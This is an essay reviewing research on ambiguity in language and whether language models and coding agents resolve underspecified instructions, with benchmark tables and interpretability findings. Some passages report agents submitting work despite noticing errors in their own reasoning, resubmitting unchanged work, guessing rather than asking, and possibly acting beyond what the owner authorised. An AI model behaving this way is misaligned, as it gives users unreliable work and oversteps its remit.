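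Even at 0.08 bits of uncertainty, a reader who always takes the 99% reading will be wrong once in a hundred times, so a document with 500 such words will produce about five mistakes. Bar-Hillel admitted that a whole article might contain no sentence like the one about the pen, but he thought that even occasional mistakes meant a person would have to check the translation. That is reasonable for a contract or a set of medical instructions, and people check human translations of those too.

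### Does conversation need an exact model?

In their 2023 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, and that no machine can master language because nobody can model human conversation mathematically. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, explains their reasoning before rejecting it.

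Landgrebe and Smith start from the idea that the human brain is a complex system, by which they mean that its next behaviour depends on more than its last step or two and that averaging its behaviour over time and space loses information. They say the same of language. People understand each other because they share a background and interpret each remark in the light of their current intentions, which keep changing. They conclude that there is no fixed distribution of conversations from which anyone could draw adequate training data. They argue that a machine trained on past conversations will have the wrong model for the next one, and will sooner or later miss a pun or answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question.

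Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most that nobody knows how to build such a model. They offer no proof of impossibility like Alan Turing's for the halting problem, which showed that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. They say that no *known* type of mathematics can model complex systems, and they cite physicists such as Richard Feynman for the view that no new type will come along. Rapaport also asks why the model would have to be exact. People miss puns and respond badly to emergencies under pressure, and friends manage to talk even though nobody can predict what a friend will say next. He thinks any useful model has to ignore most of the world, because otherwise there would be too much to take in before acting.

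I think Rapaport has the stronger argument. Dependence on more than a step or two is not much of an obstacle to a language model, because it bases each prediction on its whole input, which can run to many pages. The point about training data is more serious, because future conversations will differ from past ones. But this implies only that models will make mistakes, and more of them in unfamiliar situations, not that they will be unable to converse. Landgrebe and Smith thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data for a network whose replies would suit any given conversation as a whole. Rapaport, who doubts that ChatGPT understands anything, remarked in July 2023 that it arguably produced such replies already.

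### Noticing an ambiguity and asking about it

A listener who can't tell what a speaker means can also ask. To do that, a model has to notice that a sentence has more than one plausible reading, and early results on this were poor. In *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language*, Saba (2023) asked a model how many states were involved in "Every senator in a key electoral state voted for the amendment." It answered one, although most readers would think of several. When told to "put the book on the table in the briefcase", it took the table to be in the briefcase. Saba predicted that models of any scale would always fail at such inferences because they lack background knowledge. Bar-Hillel had made the same diagnosis, but Saba's support for it here was a single answer to each of a few prompts in 2023. On the AmbiEnt benchmark, a more systematic test of ambiguity from the same year, the models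 of the time also often struggled with sentences that had several readings.

A more recent experiment tests separately whether models notice ambiguity and whether they ask about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) took 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, where annotators had marked 575 of them as having several interpretations and 425 as having one. Many of the ambiguous questions are underspecified, in the sense used in the first section. For example, "Who was the president?" omits the year, and "Who played Annie?" omits the film. The researchers gave each question to ten models twice, first asking for an answer and then asking whether the question was ambiguous. Another model classified each answer by whether it contained a clarifying question.

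Most of the models correctly labelled 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them. When asked to answer the same questions, they typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time, and every model asked for clarification in fewer than 5% of cases. Su and Cardie conclude that models can recognise more ambiguity than their answers show. They suspect that training causes this, since human raters tend to reward replies that look helpful, but they didn't train any models to test the idea.

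The table gives the results for six of the models, in per cent, without any reference material to consult.

| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 |
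| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 |

The middle column suggests that "knowing" overstates what the models did. Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, caught about 70% of the ambiguous questions but also called 68% of the clear ones ambiguous, so its answers were almost no help in telling the two apart. The best of the ten models averaged about 62% accuracy across the two kinds of question, with each kind weighted equally, while guessing would average 50%. The low scores may be partly due to the prompt, which told the models to count a question as ambiguous if it lacked context or could refer to different times. A strict reader could fault many ordinary questions on those grounds.

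The figures for how often the models asked questions should also be read with caution. The models had been prompted to answer, which hardly encourages questions. The sorting scheme also had no category for a reply that covers several readings, such as one that names the Annie of each film. It would have counted this as a plain answer, though it may be the most useful reply to a question about film casts. Still, some of the behaviour is hard to justify. When the researchers supplied passages from Wikipedia, the models became more accurate but asked even less often, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate falling from 2.3% to 0.3%. The passages could have shown the models that there was more than one Annie, but the models seem to have treated them as a sign that the question had an answer.

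All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 several generations behind. One table in the paper's appendix lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in place of the 3.5 versions, but those have successors too. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how current systems behave. They also come from trivia questions, where a wrong guess does almost no harm, and an agent about to delete files has much better reasons to ask.

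### Words that people had reason to leave open

In the examples so far, there was a right answer because the speaker had one pen or one Annie in mind. But people also use words whose meaning nobody has settled, sometimes deliberately. Diplomats draft a clause loosely so that states with opposed interests can all sign it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it *ambiguity collapse* when a model has to apply such a word and settles its meaning alone, as ChatGPT did with "sex acts" for the Iowa school district. They exclude cases like the box in the pen, where context leaves only one sensible reading.

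One of their cases is an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". The judge, Kevin Newsom, consulted ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. Its answer was that the installation could count as landscaping, but other prompts produced the opposite answer, each time with a tidy explanation. A judge would normally compare definitions, consider what each would imply, and publish reasons for a decision that a higher court could overturn. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that people and institutions routinely settle the meanings of words. They think models are different because one system can give a word the same meaning for an enormous number of users, who tend to treat its answer as final and have nobody to appeal to.

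Models also have to interpret open words when they judge their own replies. The AI company Anthropic has trained its models with a constitution, a list of principles in ordinary English that a model uses to criticise and correct its replies. The principles include terms such as "harmful" and refer to what is good for humanity. When researchers had a panel of separately trained models apply these principles, the models disagreed about what is good for humanity in 85% of the scenarios. Gur-Arieh and colleagues would find it more worrying if the principles were tightened until the models agreed, because that would hide the fact that reasonable people differ.

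This complaint is about who gets to decide, and it doesn't help the sceptic with step 3. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also acknowledge that picking a reading isn't always a fault, since a model that listed every sense of every word would be useless. The model needs to distinguish words whose meaning is settled by context from words whose meaning people still dispute. In Su and Cardie's test, the older models were bad at a simpler version of this task. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe one way round the problem, which Dave Wilner proposed for moderating online content. A model judges each post several times, using differently worded versions of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, the post goes back to the people who write the policy, who can decide what they meant.

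## What do agents do when instructions are ambiguous or incomplete?

A user can read and correct a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent that misreads an instruction acts on the mistake and bases later actions on it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent preparing a quarterly report. The agent takes 30 actions to build a table by calendar quarter, then learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. Asking at the second step would have avoided nearly all of that work.

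They express the idea as an inequality. Let V(t) be the value of receiving a missing piece of information at time t, and C(t) the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on it. Then V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)). If 60% of the actions rested on a guess about the goal, a correction is worth at most 40% of what it would have been worth at the start. The inequality is too strict if taken literally. An agent whose first action was wrong has a C of 1, so a correction would be worthless, but the agent can start again.

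Their experiment is more informative than the formula. They took 84 tasks whose instructions lacked a piece of information, and supplied it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the actions the task normally takes. They sent it as a casual message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The table shows the percentage of tasks that models completed in at least one of three attempts. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks with software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code. "Goal" means what the user wants, and "input" means where to find the data.

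| What was missing | Nothing missing | Told at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

On the short jobs, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it late did not help. In one of these jobs, every model had already finished its output in the wrong format by the 90% mark. Gulati and colleagues claim that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but in their own results for code repair, learning the goal at the 90% mark still raised success from 46% to 71%, perhaps because an agent can go back and edit a file. Small differences mean little because each row is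 based on only 18 to 28 pairings of a task with a model.

### Dijkstra's objection

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that people shouldn't instruct machines in ordinary language. In a note from the late 1970s, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, he attacked the hope that programming would become easier once computers accepted English. He regarded formal notation as a privilege, because a few simple rules exclude nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native language. He also doubted that a machine that accepted looser instructions would save work, since people and machines would still have to communicate and both might end up with more to do.

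Coding agents now turn English instructions into programs, which is roughly what Dijkstra thought foolish. The code is still formal text, so the agent writing it has to decide everything that the English left open. Dijkstra was right that somebody must make those decisions, but a formal language exposes only some of the gaps. A compiler, which checks code and translates it for the machine, will reject a variable that nobody has defined but accept a program that charges a customer twice.

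### An order to pay again

Suppose the checkout in an online shop keeps timing out, and its owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request is clear, but the shop's logs show that a payment that times out has usually gone through, and only the reply has been lost. Retrying these payments would therefore charge many customers twice. A better agent would read the payment records, find that the shop had already taken the money, and complete the order without a second charge.

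This example comes from *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes the *stated requirements* in an instruction from the *true requirements* of the task, such as charging each order exactly once. The paper calls it *outcome alignment* when an agent satisfies the true requirements while the instruction still omits some of them. Liu and colleagues had annotators examine 100 real sessions with coding agents. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction omitted something that later proved necessary. The annotators thought an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later additions from what was already available, including errors that had appeared during the work, while the rest had to come from the user.

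The payment case is an illustration, but their benchmark, TiGanEval, contains 64 tasks of the same kind, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each task has five true requirements, which a program can check. The agent can discover all five from the code, from records of past runs or by running experiments. The owner's opening message covers none of the five in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%, and may include a mistaken theory about the cause of the problem. The agent can question the owner, played by a language model, but the owner doesn't know the missing requirements either.

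When the agent delivers its work, a hidden program tests it. If the work fails, the owner complains about a visible consequence, such as a double charge, and the agent can try again. It can deliver up to four times. For comparison, the agent also gets one attempt at each task with a message that states all five requirements. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which eight frontier models met all five.

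| Model | Full instruction | Partial instruction, first delivery | Partial instruction, after up to four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.8 | 4.7 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.9 | 3.1 | 23.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 59.4 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3 | 25.0 | 60.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1 | 10.9 | 31.3 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 |

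Every model lost between 53 and 67 points at the first delivery. These figures understate how much the models worked out, because work that meets four of the five requirements still counts as a failure. GPT-5.6-Sol met an average of 4.4 requirements with the full instruction and 2.4 with the partial one. The partial instructions covered only 0.7 on average, so the model met at least 1.7 requirements that it hadn't been given. Still, missing a single requirement can leave the work broken, as when a shop charges customers twice.

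The research tasks were harder. GPT-5.6-Sol completed a third of them with the full instruction and none with the partial one, even after four deliveries. Liu and colleagues suggest that a missing software requirement often shows up when the agent runs the program, while a missing requirement about controls or measurement ranges produces no error message, so the agent has to find it by reading the records.

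None of the eight models came from Anthropic or Google, although Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 drafted the tasks. People then reviewed and repaired the tasks, and had to judge whether the evidence in each project pointed to a single correct behaviour. If they sometimes got this wrong, some of the failures would be reasonable guesses where the evidence allowed more than one behaviour.

### What the agents did with the evidence

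The large losses occurred even though Liu and colleagues had told the agents to treat the owner's messages as evidence and to investigate the project. In a control condition, they told the same models to carry out only the explicit requests and infer nothing further. The models told to investigate met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements at the first delivery. However, the control was artificial because it forbade the agents to fix unrelated defects they noticed. An agent with ordinary instructions might score somewhere between the two. An agent encouraged to infer what its owner wants may also do things the owner never authorised.

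Making the agent plan first didn't help much. Liu and colleagues tested three models in *plan mode*, where the agent could read files, run experiments and ask questions but couldn't edit anything until it had written a plan. Kimi-K3's share of fully successful tasks fell from 21.9% to 17.2%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 25.0% to 21.9%, and GPT-5.6-Luna's stayed at 3.1%. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task.

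An audit of 100 failed attempts gives a clearer idea of what went wrong. In 72 of them, the main fault was mishandling evidence about the requirements:

- In 25 attempts, the agent replaced a rule that the project documented with one of its own and kept to it across deliveries.
- In 21, the agent ran a test that displayed the fault, but never fixed it.
- In 11, it repaired the case the owner complained about and left the general problem.
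- In 10, it followed the owner's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it.
- In 5, it never ran the experiment that would have settled the matter.

In another 4 cases, a repair broke something that had worked, and the remaining 24 ended in breakdowns such as endlessly repeating the same call. Besides the eight models in the table, the audit covered four small ones, which accounted for 14 of the breakdowns. So failing to find the relevant evidence was a smaller problem than failing to act on it. In the 21 cases where a test showed the fault, more exploration would not have helped.

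Agents also had difficulty using the complaints. In one task, the owner reported that a program had failed to release a network connection after reading a response. The full rule required the program to close the connection exactly once, whether the reading finished, failed or stopped halfway. Many agents fixed only the case in the complaint. Across the eight frontier models, 40% of the requirements that an owner complained about were still unmet two deliveries later. The same models met 84% of those requirements when the full instruction stated them, so they could usually write the code.

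Models could differ greatly on the same task. In one case, an owner asked for a nightly check of his company's computer settings. He didn't mention that a problem that cleared up and later returned should get a new entry, but the recorded runs showed it. GPT-5.6-Luna met one of the five requirements at first and all of them by its fourth delivery, including one that no complaint had mentioned. GPT-5.6-Sol met two at first and never met more. It twice submitted unchanged work after checking it against its own idea of what was correct.

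### When only a person has the answer

Questions were of little use in TiGanEval, because the owner was missing the same information as the agent. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents when a simulated colleague has the missing information. It uses 300 tasks, half code repairs and half database queries, with facts removed that only the colleague can supply. One query concerns "quick pit stops" in motor racing, but the database doesn't define "quick". Each task has three to five such gaps, called blockers, and the agent must resolve all of them to pass.

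The agent can ask as many questions as it likes. A language model compares each question with a list of the blockers and returns either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". To discourage agents from asking about everything, Trinh and colleagues combine two measures. *Recall* is the share of blockers the agent resolves, and *precision* is the share of its questions that hit one. Their score is

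Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five blockers with 50 questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, so it scores only 14.5%.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when the instructions included all the information it needed, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for missing information. On code repair, it fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. GPT-5.4 fell further, from 86.0% to 17.3% on databases and from 67.3% to 1.3% on code. GPT-5.5, which Trinh and colleagues tested later, reached 32% on code, so at least part of the weakness shrank within a few model releases.

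Much of the drop again comes from the requirement to resolve every blocker. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the database blockers, and a database task has about four. If the chance of resolving each blocker were independent, the model would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts, and would have about a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. This is close to the 39.3% it scored, which suggests that its main problem was failing to ask the necessary questions, and that it could usually complete the task once it had the answers.

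The simulated colleague was also less helpful than most real ones. It rejected broad questions, and each question could resolve only one blocker. But some of the models' behaviour was hard to excuse. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average and guessed the rest of the missing information. In 9 of 20 database failures of one kind, Claude Opus 4.6 noted in its reasoning that something was wrong but submitted its answer anyway. Asking everything at the start wouldn't solve the problem, because many gaps appear only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database task but not inspect the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%.

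Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, distinguish between noticing that information is missing and using the answers to questions about it. They took 500 bug reports that human reviewers had judged complete enough to work from, and used GPT-4o to shorten them to vague summaries. Agents worked from the full report, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a simulated user who had the full report and whom they were required to question. With the simulated user, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, and interaction raised success by as much as 74% relative to the summary alone.

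The results were much worse when the agents could choose whether to ask. They received either a full report or a summary and were told they could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the summaries. This fell to 18% when the prompt stressed the importance of asking, and it asked unnecessarily about only 3% of the full reports. Other models hardly distinguished between summaries and full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, and Llama 3.1 70B, with the strongest encouragement, asked about 94% of the summaries and 93% of the full reports. Su and Cardie saw a similar reluctance to ask when older chatbots answered ambiguous trivia questions.

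These models are now old, and the test may have made some of them look better than they were. Vijayvargiya and colleagues noticed that Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled in missing details from its internal knowledge. The fault reports were public, so they may have been in its training data. Trinh and colleagues avoided this set of problems for that reason.

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions of simulated office work to see when agents would ask questions. They warned the agents that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session and Claude halfway through. On the short jobs in the earlier table, knowing the goal had lost most of its value by then. The office tasks can't show how much the delay mattered, because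 models rarely completed them even with full instructions.

Training can make models better at asking for clarification. Trinh and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, a reward of 0.3 for each question that identified a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward for the share of blockers it had found. After reinforcement learning on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and solved more of the 30 held-out tasks. A version trained only on database tasks also improved on code, and one trained only on code improved on database tasks. This is evidence against the idea that ambiguity puts a fixed limit on what models can do, though the simulated colleague and the scoring were the same in training and testing.

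### Questions in real use

Anthropic's study of its own coding agent, Claude Code, seems to point the other way. The company reported in February 2026 that, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Unlike the experiments, the study covered real users doing real work. The finding is good evidence that agents don't always proceed without asking.

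But the study compares how often the agent asked questions with how often users interrupted it, not with how often it should have asked. A user who doesn't notice a wrong assumption won't interrupt, so the agent's failure to ask won't show up in the comparison. An agent can also ask often and still miss the information it needs. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per code task in HiL-Bench, more than any of the other three models in the main comparison, but resolved only 35% of the blockers. Anthropic was also studying a product it sells, so an independent check of the sessions would be useful.

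### Would a human contractor do better?

The experiments provide little evidence against natural language itself. The full instructions in TiGanEval are also in English, and the eight models completed 61 to 83% of the tasks with them. The partial instructions failed because they left out information. Translating "pay again" into exact code would not supply the missing rule about charging once. In HiL-Bench, 42% of the blockers are missing facts and 22% are contradictions, so only 36% are ambiguities in the sceptic's sense.

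Ambiguity still matters in that last group, and Dijkstra could fairly reply that a formal specification would have made the person writing the instructions notice some of the gaps. Most of the failures described here, though, happen because agents infer poorly what a person needs or misjudge whether to investigate, ask or go ahead. These failures count against today's agents as autonomous workers, but they don't show that a language model could never learn to do better.

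People wrote or checked many of the tasks in the four studies, but none of the studies measured how often a programmer with the same brief, tools and time would succeed. A contractor couldn't guess most of the answers in HiL-Bench either, because Trinh and colleagues threw out blockers that an experienced developer could fill with a standard default. Vijayvargiya and colleagues count an instruction as underspecified only if an expert couldn't solve the task from it. A competent contractor would have to notice the gap and ask, and many would probably do so more reliably than an agent that never asks.

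It is harder to tell from TiGanEval whether human programmers would do better than agents. An engineer who has worked on payments would probably think of double charges before opening the logs, but might well miss a rule about how a nightly report should count its entries. The real sessions that Liu and colleagues examined also show that people giving instructions often don't know what they need until the work is under way, which would hinder a human contractor as much as an agent. To find out, someone would have to give the same 64 briefs to programmers who had never seen the projects and score them on all five requirements.

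## Does intelligence require more than language?

An agent that never misread an instruction might still be unable to carry it out. Some critics accept that models handle English well but argue that intelligence needs something else, and their objections each predict different failures. Neuroscientists have found that people can think without language. Yann LeCun says that text omits most of what people know about the physical world. Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, says that a system has to learn from the results of its own actions.

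### Thought without words

A stroke that damages much of the left side of the brain can cause global aphasia, in which a person loses nearly all ability to speak, read, write or understand speech. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews studies of people with severe aphasia who could still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and work out what someone else was thinking. In a 2005 study, Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men who had trouble telling who did what to whom in a sentence. The men still knew that order matters in subtraction, and they could solve sums with brackets.

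Brain imaging also suggests that language and reasoning rely on different brain areas. When healthy people read or listen, a network of areas mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes becomes active. When the same people do sums or logic puzzles, that network hardly responds and other areas become active instead. Some people also speak fluently despite severe difficulty with reasoning.

There is strong evidence that a person can reason without using language at the time. But it comes from adults who had language before their strokes, and most of them presumably learned arithmetic through spoken instruction. It therefore doesn't show that they could have learned to reason so well without language, and Fedorenko and colleagues stress how much knowledge people pass on through it.

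*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) applies this work to AI. It distinguishes *formal competence* (knowing a language's rules and patterns) from *functional competence* (using language to do things in the world). Choosing "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" takes formal competence. Functional competence includes reasoning, keeping track of a situation and guessing what other people know. Mahowald and colleagues found that models had surprisingly good formal competence but patchy functional competence, which often required extra training or outside tools.

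This suggests that models trained to predict text will learn to write well before they learn to reason well, which is what happened. The gap has since narrowed considerably, largely through the extra training and tools that Mahowald and colleagues mentioned. Models now write working software and prove difficult theorems. Some functional failures remain. For example, the coding agents understood the grammar of an owner's complaint but fixed only the case he complained about.

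The separation of language and thought in the brain doesn't show what a network can learn from text. Much of that text records its writers' reasoning, as in proofs, diagnoses and arguments about what a politician will do next. A system that could reproduce the reasoning would predict such text better than one that couldn't. Researchers would have to study networks, rather than people with aphasia, to find out whether training produces this reasoning or some shortcut.

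### Words inside the vectors

Language models don't compute with sentences either. Between taking in a token and producing the next one, a model passes vectors through a long stack of layers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside Anthropic's Claude models for vectors that represent something the model could say but hasn't said. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

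J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ when the model processes token t, and h_final,t′ is the vector at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The formula measures how much a slight change in the first would alter the second, averaged over positions in the text and a thousand prompts. The model's last step turns the final vector into a score for every token. The researchers combined J_ℓ with that step to get one direction for each token. Moving the vector at layer ℓ in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token at some point. They call the set of vectors that can be built from a few of these directions the *J-space*.

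To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model needs to identify the animal as a spider, a step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Partway through the layers, the direction for "spider" was strong in the model's activation vector. When the researchers swapped it for "ant" and left the rest of the vector alone, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar unstated step, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

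Another experiment shows that Sonnet 4.5 does not need the J-space for everything. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while it read a question about the passage.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
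| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway (it did) | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar for eight passages. The model used the J-space to name a passage's language or reason about it, but not to continue writing in that language.

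The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. The model judged grammar and answered multiple-choice questions almost as well as before, but its accuracy on problems with a hidden step fell almost to zero at the strongest setting. This looks somewhat like the reverse of aphasia, since the model could still write fluently but could no longer connect one fact to another. It also resembles the split between formal and functional competence, but not exactly, because translation and sonnet-writing got much worse too.

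The title's "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which specialised processes run separately and unconsciously, and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them at once. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space does a similar job. A model can report the J-space's contents, change them when told to, reason with them and use the same contents for many tasks, while most processing goes on elsewhere. They don't claim that a model is built like a brain. They found no clearly separate processors, and information passes through the layers once instead of circulating. They also take no position on whether models have experiences.

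These results only partly support the common defence of language models that they think in vectors and not in words. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the vectors, so most of the computation is not in anything like words. But the hidden reasoning steps depended heavily on the small word-like part. For 90 prompts, the researchers built a representation of the hidden step without using J_ℓ, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder, which carried 85 to 90% of the variation, did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading into the J-space.

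So these models can reason without writing sentences, but much of that reasoning seems to use concepts that have names. The method may exaggerate how much, because it finds only concepts that a single token can name and can't show how those concepts fit together. Anthropic was also studying its own models, though outsiders can apply the method to models whose weights are public.

### What nobody writes down

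Browning and LeCun (2022) argue in *AI and the Limits of Language* that a system trained on language alone would have only a shallow understanding of the world, however much text it was given. They reason that speakers leave out whatever their listeners already know, and that people keep much of their knowledge in other forms, such as maps, mental pictures and practised movements.

In his talks, LeCun has compared the amount of data a young child sees with the amount of text used to train a language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two optic nerves together carry two million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A training set of 30 trillion tokens, at three bytes each, contains 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. But bytes are a poor measure of knowledge. A minute spent looking at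 a wall counts for as much as a minute spent watching someone cook, and a physics textbook condenses centuries of observation into a few million bytes.

One of LeCun's predictions has clearly failed. In a 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Chatbots now answer questions about this correctly. Either people had written enough for a model to infer it, or the models learned it from something other than text. Leading models now also train on images, so the objection to text alone no longer fully applies to them.

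LeCun's alternative is a system built around a *world model*, which predicts how the state of the world will change after a given action. To plan, the system tries out sequences of actions inside the model and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. The model predicts an abstract summary of what comes next, because nobody could predict every pixel in a video of a tree on a windy day. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, follows this approach. After training on over a million hours of video and then on fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories it had never seen.

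Moving a cup after training on so little robot data is impressive, but it is far from general intelligence. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that develops world models. In September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy reported that he still considered language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His separate argument about planning is that errors accumulate as a model writes one token after another.

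*NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report from a 2025 workshop, proposes that general intelligence requires a body, real or simulated. Its main argument is that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. This is weak evidence, because those agents are also all made of living cells, and we can't tell from them which of their shared features intelligence requires.

The claim about missing physical knowledge is more convincing when it concerns skill. If it is right, models will fail at tasks that depend on things people rarely record, such as how a jar lid feels just before it comes loose. Robots still seem much less capable in an unfamiliar kitchen than agents are in an unfamiliar program. It remains unclear whether a superintelligence would need such skills, because a system could outdo every mathematician without them.

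### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

People who think that prediction leads to understanding often argue that a model must represent how the world works in order to predict it well. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this idea on planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which lets an astronomer predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to much else:

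F = G m₁m₂ / r²

F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. The data contained only the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. The model learned to predict the next positions almost perfectly, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

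They then trained the model a little more to predict the force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had learned Newtonian mechanics. Its predictions were poor. A program that searched for a formula to fit them found a different absurd law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

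That comparison favored the simple program, because a planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so the transformer couldn't infer the mass from positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by revealing two force values for each test orbit, and the transformer still failed. This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee knowledge of the underlying law.

This result is weaker evidence that prediction can't lead to such knowledge. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens. They cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, its internal map of space was badly distorted, so it lacked the reliable distance r needed to calculate 1/r².

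Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions it could see. Newton's law needs only two. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position relative to the sun and a is its acceleration, which gravity determines from that position. The table shows how accurately the researchers could read the force and the shape of the orbit from the network's internal vectors, where 1 is perfect.

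| Past positions the network could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given a long history of positions, the network fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, but when given only two it had to use a method closer to Newton's. The ellipse gave more accurate long-range predictions, so training didn't favor the force. But the researchers already knew Newton's answer when they chose two positions and looked for a force. Reading a force from the network's vectors also doesn't show that the network would use it on a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested.

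Their results on the board game Othello are also less discouraging than those on orbits. A transformer that had learned to predict legal moves often represented the board only well enough to tell which moves were legal. Yet after further training, it could tell which colour had more pieces 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for a network that had never learned to predict moves. Learning to predict moves had therefore taught it something about the board that was useful for another task.

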